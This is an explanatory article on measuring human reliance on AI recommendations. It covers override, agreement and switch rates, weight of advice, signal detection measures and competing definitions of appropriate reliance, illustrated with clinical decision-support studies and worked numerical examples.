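# Override frequency and override timing as measures of how people rely on AI recommendations

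## What counts as an override, and how is its frequency counted?

Many AI systems recommend an action and leave the decision to a person. For example, hospital software may propose a dose, or a coding agent may ask permission to run a command. A person overrides a recommendation by doing something else after they could have known what it was. Organisations log overrides because doing so takes almost no effort. Researchers use these logs to measure how often and how soon people override, in order to study reliance, the extent to which people's decisions follow from a system's advice. To judge whether people rely on a system well, an observer also has to know how often the recommendations were wrong, among both those accepted and those overridden.

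Sepsis is a life-threatening response to infection in which blood pressure can collapse. Physicians treating it have to choose how much intravenous fluid to give and whether to add a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) presented difficult cases of this kind to 228 American critical care physicians. One group saw a single treatment plan that an AI system recommended for the next four hours. Choosing that plan meant accepting the recommendation, and choosing any other meant overriding it. Physicians accepted the recommendation in 26.8% of decisions, so the override rate was about 73%.

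A hospital manager who saw only that figure might wrongly conclude that the doctors were wasting a good tool. Five sepsis specialists had scored every possible plan in advance, and physicians in this group picked a top-scoring plan 56.3% of the time. If they had always followed the system, they would have done so only 31.8% of the time.

Over-reliance means accepting a wrong recommendation, and under-reliance means overriding a correct one. Reliance is calibrated when a person accepts or overrides each recommendation according to how likely it is to be right. Even with calibrated reliance, someone who follows advice that is right nine times in ten will sometimes accept a wrong recommendation. That mistake will be counted in hindsight as over-reliance, even though following the advice was reasonable.

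Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, point to a contradiction in the case-by-case definition. When people with AI advice do better than people working alone but worse than the AI alone, they seem to have relied on it too little. Yet in several such experiments, most of the lost accuracy came from accepting wrong advice, which is relying too much under that definition. They propose comparing people with an ideal decision-maker who sees the same information and follows the AI at whatever rate gives the best expected result. A person who follows the AI more often than that is over-relying.

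### Reliance and trust

Reliance is a behavior, distinct from the trust a person feels. Parasuraman and Riley (1997) used "misuse" for over-reliance on automation, which they linked to failures of monitoring and to biased decisions. Dzindolet, Dawe and colleagues (2001), in *A Framework of Automation Use*, describe the opposite failure, "disuse", as the under-use of an automated aid. Calibration began as a property of trust, and Kraus (2019), in *The more you know*, traces the idea of trust that corresponds exactly to what a system can do back to Muir's 1987 work. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, combined these ideas. They treated trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent will help a person reach a goal in an uncertain situation, and argued that trust guides reliance when a machine is too complex to understand fully.

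People's stated attitudes toward an AI are only loosely related to how much they rely on it. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) compared people's answers to a trust questionnaire with how often they followed an AI's advice. The correlation was 0.425, so the questionnaire accounted for about 18% of the variation in behaviour. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, studied 86 intensive care doctors and found no significant association between enthusiasm for AI and how close the doctors' doses came to the AI's. Liu, Barreto and colleagues (2023), in *Discrepancy between perceptions and acceptance of clinical decision support systems*, interviewed 13 hospital pharmacists about a tool for dosing the antibiotic vancomycin. Nine agreed that it could improve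 their decisions, but when its dose differed from their own, the pharmacists mostly kept their own.

*Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026) found that trust did predict behaviour among doctors making diagnoses. The doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low and 40% otherwise. This result probably differs from Nagendran's because of when the questions were asked. Srinivasan and Thomason asked about trust after every case, once the doctor had learned whether the AI was right, whereas Nagendran and colleagues asked about general attitudes before the experiment began. Even so, a satisfaction survey is a poor substitute for a record of what people did.

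### Seeing the advice first, or deciding first

In a one-stage design, the person sees the recommendation before making any decision. The record contains only one recommendation and one decision, so if they match, nobody can tell whether the person followed the advice or would have made the same decision anyway. Matches can be common even without advice. Sivaraman and colleagues also ran their system on old hospital records from clinicians who had never seen it, and the clinicians had made the same choice as the system in 67.6% of decisions about fluid and 90.5% of decisions about vasopressors. If the system had been in use, those same choices would have counted as acceptances.

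A comparison group without advice partly solves the problem. In the experiment with live physicians, those deciding unaided picked the AI's plan 8.0% of the time, against 26.8% for those who saw it recommended. If the recommendation drove nobody away from a plan they would have chosen anyway, it changed 18.8 of every 92 decisions that would otherwise have gone to another plan, or about one in five. Nagendran and colleagues compared doses in the same way. Doctors who saw the AI's figure prescribed fluid at rates that differed by an average of 90 ml an hour from those of doctors who did not see it. Such comparisons measure the average effect of advice on a group but cannot identify the individual decisions it changed.

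A two-stage design can show whether a person relies on a recommendation. The person records a decision, sees the recommendation, and then may revise the decision. In Srinivasan and Thomason's experiments, each participant worked through 30 problems this way, and the AI's answer came with a stated confidence. Reliance can be observed when the person's first answer differs from the advice, because only then does the person have to choose between them. Guo and colleagues define a person's reliance level as the probability of choosing the AI's answer given that it differs from the person's own, and they leave it undefined where the two agree.

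When the right answer is known, disagreements between a person and the AI can be sorted into four outcomes. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025) adopts this classification from earlier work. A person who starts with the right answer and receives wrong advice can keep the answer or give it up, and giving it up counts as over-reliance. A person who starts with a wrong answer and receives right advice can accept the correction or reject it, and rejecting it counts as under-reliance.

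The four-outcome scheme leaves out the common case in which the person and the system independently make the same mistake and the person sticks to it. Under the ordinary definition this is over-reliance, because the person accepted a wrong recommendation, but the four-outcome scheme doesn't treat it as evidence either way. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and found that ten used the ordinary definition and ten used the four-outcome scheme. Two studies can therefore report "over-reliance" rates that count different events.

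Twenty of those 22 experiments used a two-stage design at least in part, but this design has drawbacks. Cao, Liu and Huang (2024), in *Designing for Appropriate Reliance*, cite experiments in which delaying the AI's suggestion made people less likely to accept wrong ones. A two-stage experiment may therefore understate over-reliance in a workplace where the advice comes first. The first decision may also not stay independent of the AI. Von Felten and colleagues had 46 people sort fictitious patients into colds, influenza and dengue, and noticed that repeated contact with the AI could influence the answers participants gave before seeing its advice. If people learn to anticipate the AI's advice, disagreements disappear from the record in the cases where it has influenced them most.

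### The main counts

Four quantities cover most of what studies and logs contain:

- Override rate = overrides ÷ recommendations the person had a chance to override
- Agreement rate = final decisions that match the recommendation ÷ the same total
- Switch rate = first decisions changed to match the recommendation ÷ first decisions that differed from it
- Weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

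None of these measures requires knowing whether the recommendation was right. When that is known, the override rate can be split into a catch rate, which is the share of wrong recommendations that people overrode, and a false override rate, which is the share of correct ones they overrode.

The agreement rate is 100% minus the override rate, provided both use the same total. The switch rate excludes every case in which the person already agreed. The term "reliance" can refer to either rate. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) defines it as the proportion of AI recommendations that people follow, which is an agreement rate. Guo and colleagues use it for what is in effect a switch rate.

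A single switch rate can also hide the fact that someone switches more readily from one answer than from the other. In the skin cancer task that Cao and colleagues gave to laypeople, participants' willingness to switch depended on their initial answer, and they tended towards false alarms rather than missed cancers. Someone who readily changes "benign" to "malignant" but rarely the reverse may have a moderate overall switch rate that doesn't reflect how often they switch in either direction.

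Weight of advice is for numbers, such as doses or forecasts. If a doctor first writes 100 ml an hour, sees a recommendation of 200 and settles on 150, the weight is (150 − 100) ÷ (200 − 100) = 0.5. Zero means the advice had no effect and one means full adoption. A doctor who moves away from the advice gets a negative weight, and one who overshoots it gets a weight above one. The formula has no value when the first estimate already equals the advice, and it becomes erratic when they nearly coincide: with a first estimate of 195 against advice of 200, a change to 205 gives a weight of 2. (The appendix to Raees and Papangelis's review prints the fraction upside down, with the advice on top.)

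The choice among these measures can change a study's conclusion. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025), 38 physicians each treated six simulated sepsis patients, for 228 trials in all. The physicians prescribed doses, saw advice that the researchers had made either safe or deliberately unsafe, and prescribed again. They changed at least one dose in 105 trials. Weight of advice did not differ significantly between safe and unsafe advice, so that measure alone would suggest that the physicians could not tell them apart. But when asked whether they would stop the recommendation if a machine were about to administer it automatically, the physicians said they would stop 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones.

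### Overrides that do not fit a yes-or-no log

Many responses to advice fall between accepting and rejecting it. One of the vancomycin pharmacists told Liu and colleagues that their response was probably "splitting the difference rather than just blindly accepting" the tool's dose. Under the strict definition, a compromise is an override because the final dose differs from the recommended one. But it is also evidence that the advice had an effect, and that evidence is lost if the log records only acceptances and overrides.

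The pharmacists' figures allow a rough estimate of how much the definition of an override affects the rate. Across 104 case discussions, their first dose differed from the tool's in 88. They kept their own dose in 69 of the 88 and were willing to change it in 19, a switch rate of at most 22%. If all 19 had adopted the tool's dose exactly, and the 16 doses that matched at first had not changed, the override rate would be 69 out of 104, or 66%. If all 19 had instead settled on a dose midway between their own and the tool's, it would be 88 out of 104, or 85%. The rate also depends on how close two doses must be to count as matching. The pharmacists were most willing to change when the two doses were already close, so a rule that treated near-identical doses as matching would reclassify some of these switches as cases with no initial disagreement.

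A decision that looks like a compromise with the advice may not have been influenced by it. Sivaraman and colleagues counted a plan as adjacent if it differed from the recommended one by a single step, in either fluid or vasopressor. Physicians who saw the recommendation chose adjacent plans in 33.2% of decisions, and unaided physicians did so in 33.3%. The advice did have an effect, but it depended on whether the recommendation was good. When it was good, adjacent choices fell from 48.7% without advice to 21.3% with it. When it was poor, they rose from 25.5% to 38.8%. That rise was not statistically significant by itself, but the contrast between good and poor advice was. Physicians also tended to accept the fluid part of a plan and adjust the vasopressor part, so that one decision contained both an acceptance and an override. Counting each drug separately would record both.

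Edits to text or code raise the same difficulty, with no grid to make it easier. A lawyer who corrects a comma in a drafted letter has in practice accepted the draft, while one who reverses its conclusion has overridden it, even though the two edits might change a similar number of characters. Counting overrides among edited drafts therefore requires a rule about which changes alter the substance. Experiments offer little help with this rule because, as Raees and Papangelis note, they have mostly used tasks with a fixed right answer and a choice between accepting and rejecting.

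None of the objective measures in their review accounts for advice that the person never opens or an acceptance that the person later takes back. Guo and colleagues exclude unopened advice by assuming that the decision-maker always consults the AI before deciding, but real users don't always do so. If a person could have opened a recommendation with one click but acted differently without looking, this meets the definition of an override, because the person could have known the recommendation. But the person didn't evaluate the recommendation, so a useful log would record such cases in a separate column. If a recommendation arrived after the decision or went to a colleague, the person had no chance to override it, so it belongs in neither the numerator nor the denominator of the override rate.

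Reversals should count as overrides only within a set time limit. A doctor who accepts a dose and corrects it ten minutes later after rereading the chart has overridden the recommendation, but one who lowers the dose the next day because of a new blood test has still accepted the original recommendation. One pharmacist in the vancomycin study described starting patients aggressively and then monitoring them closely, which would produce many later changes with no bearing on the first recommendation. Requests for help are also hard to classify because they postpone the decision. When Festor and colleagues added physicians who asked for a senior opinion to those who would have stopped unsafe advice, the figure rose from 83% to 92%. Counting them this way assumes that the senior doctor would also have rejected the advice.

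### One hundred cases, several rates

An invented example helps compare the denominators. A doctor records a dose for each of 100 patients, can then open the system's recommendation, and enters a final dose. The first dose matches the recommendation in 70 cases, and the doctor keeps it in all 70. In the other 30, the doctor adopts the system's dose in 6, moves exactly halfway towards it in 9 and keeps the first dose in 15.

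| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate | (70 + 6) ÷ 100 | 76% |
| Override rate, compromises counted as overrides | (9 + 15) ÷ 100 | 24% |
| Override rate, compromises counted as acceptances | 15 ÷ 100 | 15% |
| Overrides as a share of disagreements | (9 + 15) ÷ 30 | 80% |
| Switch rate | 6 ÷ 30 | 20% |
| Disagreements in which the doctor moved at all | (6 + 9) ÷ 30 | 50% |
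| Average weight of advice in disagreements | (6 × 1 + 9 × 0.5) ÷ 30 | 0.35 |

A vendor could truthfully report that the doctor agrees with the system 76% of the time, and a critic that the doctor overrides it in 80% of disagreements.

Excluding unopened recommendations can also change the results. Suppose the doctor never opened the recommendation in 40 of the 100 cases: 30 where the doses matched and 10 where the doctor kept a different dose. Among the 60 recommendations the doctor did read, the override rate is 14 out of 60, or 23%, almost the same as before. But the share of disagreements in which the doctor did not change the dose at all drops from half (15 out of 30) to a quarter (5 out of 20), because the doctor had not read the recommendation in 10 of those 15 cases.

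The override rate can also change when the doctor's behaviour stays the same. Suppose the same doctor sees 100 easier patients, the first dose matches the recommendation in 90 cases, and the 10 disagreements divide in the same proportions as before: 2 adoptions, 3 compromises and 5 cases where the doctor keeps the first dose. The switch rate is still 20%, but the override rate has fallen from 24% to 8%, only because fewer first doses differed from the recommendation. An organisation that saw this drop over a year could easily mistake it for growing reliance on the system.

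Comparing override rates across different kinds of system is even riskier, because the effort of overriding varies so much. A doctor overrides a drug-interaction alert by dismissing it, which is often the easiest thing to do, since one click lets the prescription go through as written. A programmer who refuses an AI agent's request to run a command has also overridden a recommendation, but approving would have taken one click, while refusing means redirecting the agent or doing the job by hand. If both take the quickest way back to their work, the doctor will have a high override rate and the programmer a low one.

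## What does an override rate reveal about over-reliance and under-reliance?

An override rate adds up two kinds of event: overrides of wrong recommendations, which prevent mistakes, and overrides of correct ones, which cause them. Let *a* be the AI's accuracy, *h* the catch rate and *f* the false override rate. A share 1 − *a* of the recommendations is wrong, and the person overrides a share *h* of those. The rest are right, and the person overrides a share *f* of those. The override rate *r* is therefore:

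*r* = (1 − *a*)*h* + *af*

A low *h* means over-reliance and a high *f* means under-reliance. An organisation can read the override rate *r* from its logs and may know *a* from an audit, but it still has one equation with two unknowns, so many pairs of *h* and *f* fit the same override rate.

Suppose three people use an AI that is right 90% of the time, and each overrides 10% of its recommendations. Every decision has two options, so overriding means choosing the other one.

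| | Catch rate | False override rate | Override rate | Override precision | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User A | 100% | 0% | 10% | 100% | 100% |
| User B | 55% | 5% | 10% | 55% | 91% |
| User C | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 82% |

All three users override exactly as often as the AI errs. A user with perfect judgement and a user with none could both produce this match, so it doesn't show that reliance is calibrated. User C overrides right and wrong recommendations at the same rate, as someone overriding at random would, and ends up eight points less accurate than the AI alone.

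*AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) separates the quantity of reliance from its quality. It defines over-reliance as accepting a larger share of recommendations than the AI gets right, and under-reliance as accepting a smaller share. None of the three users does either. The paper measures quality by where a person's final accuracy falls between the lowest and highest possible at that person's acceptance rate. For these users the range is 80% to 100%, so User A scores 1, User B 0.55 and User C 0.1.

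### What the rate can establish by itself

Knowing *r* and *a* does put limits on the catch rate:

max(0, (*r* − *a*) ÷ (1 − *a*)) ≤ *h* ≤ min(1, *r* ÷ (1 − *a*))

If an AI is right 90% of the time and the user overrides 10% of its recommendations, these limits are 0% and 100%, so the override rate does not narrow the possible range of *h*. If the override rate is 2%, the catch rate is at most 20%, so the user accepted at least 80% of the AI's errors. If the override rate is 30%, the user overrode at least 22% of the correct recommendations, even if they caught every error.

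A very low override rate can show over-reliance, and a high one under-reliance, at least in hindsight. But the same user may also have made the opposite mistake. For example, a user who overrode 2% of recommendations may have overridden only correct ones.

The limits are more useful when the AI performs poorly. The sepsis physicians described earlier overrode about 73% of the plans they saw, and only 31.8% of those plans were top-scoring. If the rest count as wrong, the physicians must have overridden at least 61% of the wrong plans and at least 16% of the top-scoring ones. They accepted 26.8% of the system's plans but chose a top-scoring plan in 56.3% of decisions, so at least four in ten of their overrides led to a top-scoring plan.

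### When overriding improves accuracy

In a two-option decision, every override of a wrong recommendation adds a right answer and every override of a correct one removes a right answer. Final accuracy is therefore *a* + (1 − *a*)*h* − *af*. Let *P* be override precision. The overrides of wrong recommendations make up a share *rP* of all recommendations, and the overrides of correct ones make up *r*(1 − *P*). Substituting these gives:

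Final accuracy = *a* + *r*(2*P* − 1)

Overriding is more accurate than accepting every recommendation only if *P* exceeds one half. The override rate multiplies the gain or loss, so someone whose precision is 40% loses two percentage points of accuracy by overriding 10% of recommendations and six by overriding 30%.

The AI's accuracy, *a*, also limits how much overriding can help. A share 1 − *a* of its recommendations is wrong, so when the override rate *r* is more than twice that share, more than half of the overrides must be mistaken. Someone who overrides more than 20% of a 90%-accurate AI's recommendations will therefore be less accurate than the AI, however well they choose which ones to override.

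Given the AI's accuracy, the override rate and the final accuracy, the accuracy formula can also be solved for *h* and *f*. Schoeffer and colleagues provide software that does this, and they applied it to a 2021 experiment by Liu, Lai and Tan, who tested different ways of explaining an AI's predictions. The AI was right 67.4% of the time. People who saw static explanations overrode 14.1% of all its recommendations, made up of 4.1% that were wrong and 10.0% that were correct. Override precision was 29%, and final accuracy was 61.5%, six points below the AI's. These participants overrode 13% of the wrong recommendations and 15% of the correct ones, so they chose which to override about as well as chance.

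Schoeffer and colleagues also re-analysed one of their own experiments, in which the AI was wrong 42.9% of the time. Without explanations, participants overrode 40.4% of its recommendations. With explanations that highlighted gendered features, they overrode 43.5%, which is closer to the error rate. But final accuracy fell from 59.5% to 58.0%, because most of the additional overrides rejected correct recommendations. The differences are small, but they show that an override rate can approach the error rate while decisions get worse.

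Precision is harder to achieve when the AI is more accurate. For *P* to exceed one half, *h* ÷ *f* must exceed *a* ÷ (1 − *a*), which is 9 when the AI is right 90% of the time, 19 at 95% and 99 at 99%. User B catches 55% of errors and overrides 5% of correct recommendations, a ratio of 11, which is just enough to improve on a 90%-accurate AI. If the vendor raises the AI's accuracy to 95% and User B's two rates stay the same, User B's overrides lower final accuracy to 93%. The override rate also falls to 7.5%, which a manager could easily read as growing confidence in a better product.

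The threshold of one half applies only when an override of a wrong recommendation always ends in the right answer. A doctor who rejects a wrong diagnosis may replace it with another wrong one. If *q* is the chance that the replacement is right, final accuracy becomes:

*a* + *r*(*P*(1 + *q*) − 1)

Overriding then helps only if *P* exceeds 1 ÷ (1 + *q*). If half of the replacements are right, precision must exceed two thirds. User B's 55% is no longer enough, and final accuracy drops from 91% to 88%. Anyone estimating precision from a sample of past overrides therefore needs to check the replacements as well as the recommendations.

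When the sample is small or overrides are few, a person can also appear to add value without being able to recognise any of the AI's errors. Schoeffer and colleagues calculated how often someone who overrides at random would beat the AI by luck. If the AI is right on seven of ten cases and the person overrides three, the chance is 18.3%. If the AI is right on 60 of 100 cases and the person overrides five, the chance is 31.4%.

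### Skill and readiness to override

Two people can have different catch rates because one is better at recognising errors or overrides more readily. Signal detection theory, developed to study how people pick out signals from noise, separates these explanations. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies the theory to people who check AI outputs for inaccuracy and unfairness.

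The model assumes that each recommendation strikes the person as more or less suspicious. Wrong recommendations seem more suspicious on average, but the two groups overlap, and the person overrides anything above some threshold. Sensitivity, written *d′*, is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. The criterion, written *c*, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between them. If *z* converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, then:

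*d′* = *z*(*h*) − *z*(*f*)

*c* = −½ [*z*(*h*) + *z*(*f*)]

A positive *c* means reluctance to override. User B has a *d′* of 1.77 and a *c* of 0.76. User C, who cannot tell right recommendations from wrong ones, has a *d′* of zero and a *c* of 1.28.

The best threshold for overriding depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. A person should override when the probability that the recommendation is wrong, multiplied by the harm from accepting an error, exceeds the probability that it is right, multiplied by the harm from a needless override. If the two harms are equal, the person should override any recommendation that is more likely wrong than right. If accepting an error is nine times as harmful, they should override any recommendation with more than a 10% chance of being wrong.

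The next table gives the results of the best threshold for someone with User B's sensitivity, again with an AI that is right 90% of the time.

| Cost of accepting an error, relative to a needless override | Catch rate | False override rate | Override rate | Override precision | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 36% | 2% | 5% | 71% | 92% |
| 3 times | 60% | 7% | 12% | 50% | 90% |
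| 9 times | 81% | 19% | 25% | 32% | 81% |

If accepting a wrong recommendation is as bad as overriding a correct one, this person should override 5% of recommendations, which is half the AI's error rate. Many of the AI's errors look no more suspicious than its correct answers, and trying to catch them would mean overriding too many correct recommendations. User B, who overrides 10%, does better than someone who accepts every recommendation, but would do even better by overriding less.

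When accepting an error is nine times as bad as a needless override, the same person should override 25% of recommendations. Two thirds of those overrides will be mistaken, and final accuracy will be nine points below the AI's, but this is still the right policy because it does less harm overall. If a needless override counts as 1 unit of harm and an accepted error as 9, accepting everything causes 90 units of harm per 100 recommendations. The total is 59 with the threshold that maximises accuracy, and 34 with the lower threshold that leads to 25% overrides. An auditor who looked only at accuracy or precision would wrongly mark this person down.

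At the other extreme, the best override rate can be near zero even when the AI makes many mistakes. Lai and Tan asked people to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. The AI was right 87% of the time, while people working alone were right 51% of the time, which is about chance. Guo and colleagues re-analysed the data and found that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained very little from the participants' own judgements. A participant who overrode 13% of the recommendations, to match the AI's error rate, would almost certainly have done worse than one who accepted them all.

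### Evidence on sensitivity and criterion

In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) applied signal detection theory to ten datasets with more than 41,000 decisions, including skin cancer diagnosis, deepfake detection and predictions of rearrest. People's first answers differed from the AI's in about a third of cases. In these disagreements, people adopted the AI's answer 34% of the time when it was right and kept their own answer 80% of the time when the AI was wrong.

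People mostly kept their own answer whether or not the AI was right, so the 80% is less reassuring than it looks by itself. The two figures correspond to a *d′* of only about 0.4. The AI disagreed with the person and was right in 21% of all cases, and disagreed and was wrong in 13%. People therefore kept their own answer against its advice in roughly 24 cases out of 100, and the AI was wrong in about 10 of those, for an override precision of about 43%. That is too low for the overrides to help overall if wrongly overriding the AI is as bad as wrongly following it.

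According to *Identifying Inefficient Strategies in Automation-Aided Signal Detection* (2022), earlier studies similarly suggested that people who receive an automated diagnosis adjust how much evidence they demand in the right direction, but by too little. For example, after an alarm, a baggage screener might need less evidence than usual to search a bag, but still demand too much.

An intervention can move the criterion without improving sensitivity. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) warns that accuracy and agreement with the AI can both fail to reveal this shift. For instance, doctors might be equally accurate with two screening tools but miss more cancers with one and order more needless biopsies with the other.

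Better information can raise sensitivity, but only if it is reliable. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good* (2026), Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles. Participants answered each puzzle alone, then saw a simulated AI's answer, labelled with high, medium or low confidence, and could revise their own. The AI was right on half of the puzzles. On eight puzzles, its right answers were labelled high confidence and its wrong answers low confidence, and participants' accuracy rose by 20 percentage points after they saw the advice. On seven others, the researchers reversed the labels, and accuracy rose by 2 points. Participants saw both kinds of puzzle mixed together and tended to accept confident answers in both. The same habit therefore led to good or bad reliance depending on how the AI's confidence was labelled, so it would be unfair to attribute the difference to the users.

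### More overrides or fewer

Two interventions can raise accuracy by the same amount in opposite ways. Schoeffer and colleagues illustrate this with an AI that is right 70% of the time and a person who overrides half of its recommendations at random, for a final accuracy of 50%. One intervention leads the person to override 70% of recommendations, including every wrong one. Another leads the person to override only 10%, all of them correct. Final accuracy is 60% in both cases:

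- More overrides: 70% + 30% − 40% = 60%
- Fewer overrides: 70% + 0% − 10% = 60%

In each sum, the second figure is the share of all recommendations that were wrong and overridden, and the third is the share that were correct and overridden. The person who overrides more catches every AI error, while the person who overrides less catches none. The two interventions would look equally good in a study that reported only accuracy, but the one that leads to fewer overrides would not protect an organisation that relies on human review to stop dangerous errors.

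Berger and colleagues' data contain a real trade-off of this kind. They compared ordinary advice with a procedure in which a person and the AI decide independently, and a second person who has not seen the AI's answer breaks any tie. They simulated the procedure by combining decisions that people had made without AI. It was 4.45 percentage points more accurate than advice, mainly because its final decisions matched the AI's more often. When the AI was right and the first person disagreed, the tie-breaker backed the AI 71% of the time, while people who received its answer as advice adopted it only 34% of the time. But when the AI was wrong in a disagreement, the tie-breaker rejected its answer only 47% of the time, while people who received it as advice rejected it 80% of the time.

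Per 100 cases, the procedure avoided about eight mistakes when the AI was right and added just under three when it was wrong. Ordinary advice is therefore better if following a wrong recommendation does more than about three times as much harm as rejecting a right one. The procedure also needs a second person in 22% to 49% of cases.

### Counting what changed after the advice

The catch rate and the false override rate depend only on the advice and the final decision. A two-stage design also records the first decision. The advice, the first decision and the final decision can each be right or wrong, which gives eight possible patterns. Raees and Papangelis show how three competing views of appropriate reliance label each pattern. The table below adds invented counts for User B, who records a first decision in 200 cases and receives 180 correct recommendations and 20 wrong ones.

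| First decision | Advice | Final decision | Cases | Traditional view | Appropriateness view | Dominance view |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | 150 | Appropriate | Not counted | Beneficial reliance |
| Right | Right | Wrong | 0 | Under-reliance | Not counted | Detrimental under-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 21 | Appropriate | Correct AI reliance | Beneficial over-reliance |
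| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 9 | Under-reliance | Incorrect self-reliance | Detrimental self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 10 | Appropriate | Correct self-reliance | Beneficial self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 2 | Over-reliance | Incorrect AI reliance | Detrimental over-reliance |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | 1 | Appropriate | Not counted | Beneficial under-reliance |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 7 | Over-reliance | Not counted | Detrimental reliance |

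The appropriateness view is the four-outcome scheme described earlier. It comes from Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, and it yields two ratios. Relative AI reliance, or RAIR, is the share of correctable mistakes that the person corrects after seeing the advice. Relative self-reliance, or RSR, is the share of right first answers that the person keeps when the advice is wrong. For User B:

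- RAIR = 21 ÷ (21 + 9) = 70%
- RSR = 10 ÷ (10 + 2) = 83%

A person who always switches to the AI's answer has a RAIR of 100% and an RSR of zero, and a person who never switches has the reverse. Each ratio alone therefore reflects both skill and readiness to override, as the catch rate does. According to *Explain To Decide* (2023), a review of research on AI explanations, Schemmer and colleagues found that explanations affected how people responded to good corrections (RAIR) but had no significant effect on how well they resisted bad advice (RSR).

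The choice of view can change how much User B appears to over-rely or under-rely on the AI. Under the traditional view, User B over-relied on 9 of the 20 wrong recommendations, or 45%. Under the appropriateness view, the figure was 2 of 12, or 17%, because the other seven wrong recommendations that User B accepted matched mistakes User B had already made. User B also under-relied in nine cases, which are 5% of all correct recommendations but 30% of those that contradicted User B's first answer.

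Both calculations are valid, but they suit different purposes. A hospital that wants to know how many of the AI's errors reach patients needs the traditional count, because a patient who gets the wrong drug is no better off if the doctor had already chosen it before seeing the AI's advice. A researcher who wants to know whether advice changes people's minds for better or worse needs RAIR and RSR.

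RAIR and RSR also discard a lot of data. Only 12 of User B's 200 cases contribute to RSR. A participant who worked through 20 similar cases would see about one such case, so an experiment has to pool many people or include far more wrong advice than a good AI would give. Some organisations make up for the shortage by deliberately inserting errors.

*Knowing About Knowing* (2023) reports a single figure alongside RAIR and RSR, the accuracy of final decisions among cases of initial disagreement. User B was right in 31 of 42 such cases, or 74%. But this figure depends on the mix of cases. If more of the disagreements came from the AI's errors, it would rise towards User B's RSR of 83% without any change in User B's behaviour.

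### Competing definitions of appropriate reliance

Two of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used the dominance view, which classifies reliance by whether the AI's influence helped or harmed the final decision. Its labels can be confusing because a person who replaces a wrong answer with the AI's correct one shows "beneficial over-reliance", even though this is the right choice under the other two views.

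The review also found that 13 of the experiments reported a measure of over-reliance, but only eight reported one of under-reliance. An intervention that makes people more suspicious of every recommendation will reduce over-reliance, and it will look like a success in a study that doesn't count the correct recommendations people reject. Twenty of the 22 experiments used novices, who may be less able to spot errors than the professionals who use such systems at work.

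Schemmer and colleagues' framework also requires the person and the AI together to outperform either of them alone before reliance counts as appropriate, as *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) explains. User B meets this condition, with a final accuracy of 91%, against 90% for the AI and 81% for User B's first decisions. One more needless override in every 50 cases would lower the final accuracy to 89%, and User B would no longer meet the condition. Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues, in *Under what influence* (2026), list a stricter formula that gives a score of 1 if RAIR and RSR are both perfect and 0 otherwise, so almost any real user would get 0.

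In *Calibrating Reliance* (2026), Cabitza, Campagner and Tontini propose a single score for appropriate reliance, which is the share of all cases that meet their criteria. A case counts if the person corrected a mistake after good advice or ended up right despite bad advice. If the person and the AI were both right throughout, the case counts only if the person became more confident, and if both were wrong throughout, only if the person became less confident. The pooled score across six sets of diagnostic experiments with more than 300 medical professionals was 0.28, and Cabitza and colleagues suggest treating any score below 0.30 as poor.

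That threshold seems too harsh. The AI contradicted the first opinion in only 27% of cases. In the other 73%, a doctor who kept the same diagnosis could score only through a change in confidence. Participants rated their confidence from 1 to 6, so a doctor already at 6 could not go higher. A correct and fully confident diagnosis that the AI confirmed would therefore count against the doctor. If User B's confidence never changed, User B would score 32 out of 200, or 0.16. Cabitza and colleagues would treat that score as a sign that corrective measures are needed, even though User B's decisions were right 91% of the time.

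The switch rate in the same experiments is easier to interpret. When the AI contradicted the professionals, they changed their answer to match it 28% of the time. People can be this reluctant to switch and still agree with an AI often. In Campagner and colleagues' data from 330 clinicians, people and AI agreed in up to 81% of cases, while the AI's effect on decision quality varied widely.

### Separating the amount of reliance from its placement

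Guo and colleagues also use their benchmark, an ideal decision-maker, to split a person's losses into two parts. Reliance loss comes from following the AI too often or too rarely, and discrimination loss comes from following it in the wrong cases.

A person and an AI disagree on ten two-option cases. Given the available information, the AI has a 90% chance of being right in five of them and a 30% chance in the other five. The ideal decision-maker follows the AI in the first five and the person in the other five, and gets 8 right on average. Always following the AI would get 6 right, and always following the person would get 4. Good judgement about whom to follow can therefore add at most 2 right answers, on average, to the better fixed policy.

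Suppose someone follows the AI in seven of the ten cases, four strong and three weak. Their expected score is 6.0. If they had chosen the best seven cases instead, their expected score would be 7.2.

- Reliance loss = (8.0 − 7.2) ÷ 2.0 = 40%
- Discrimination loss = (7.2 − 6.0) ÷ 2.0 = 60%

The person follows the AI too often, but loses more right answers by choosing the wrong cases. Telling this person to trust the AI less might not help much. Someone who followed it exactly five times, in three strong cases and two weak ones, would have no reliance loss but would still expect only 5.6 right answers, fewer than by always following the AI.

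Measuring losses in outcomes also prevents false alarms. If a person and an AI are both guessing, every override rate gives the same result, so a large gap between the actual rate and the ideal one does not make outcomes worse.

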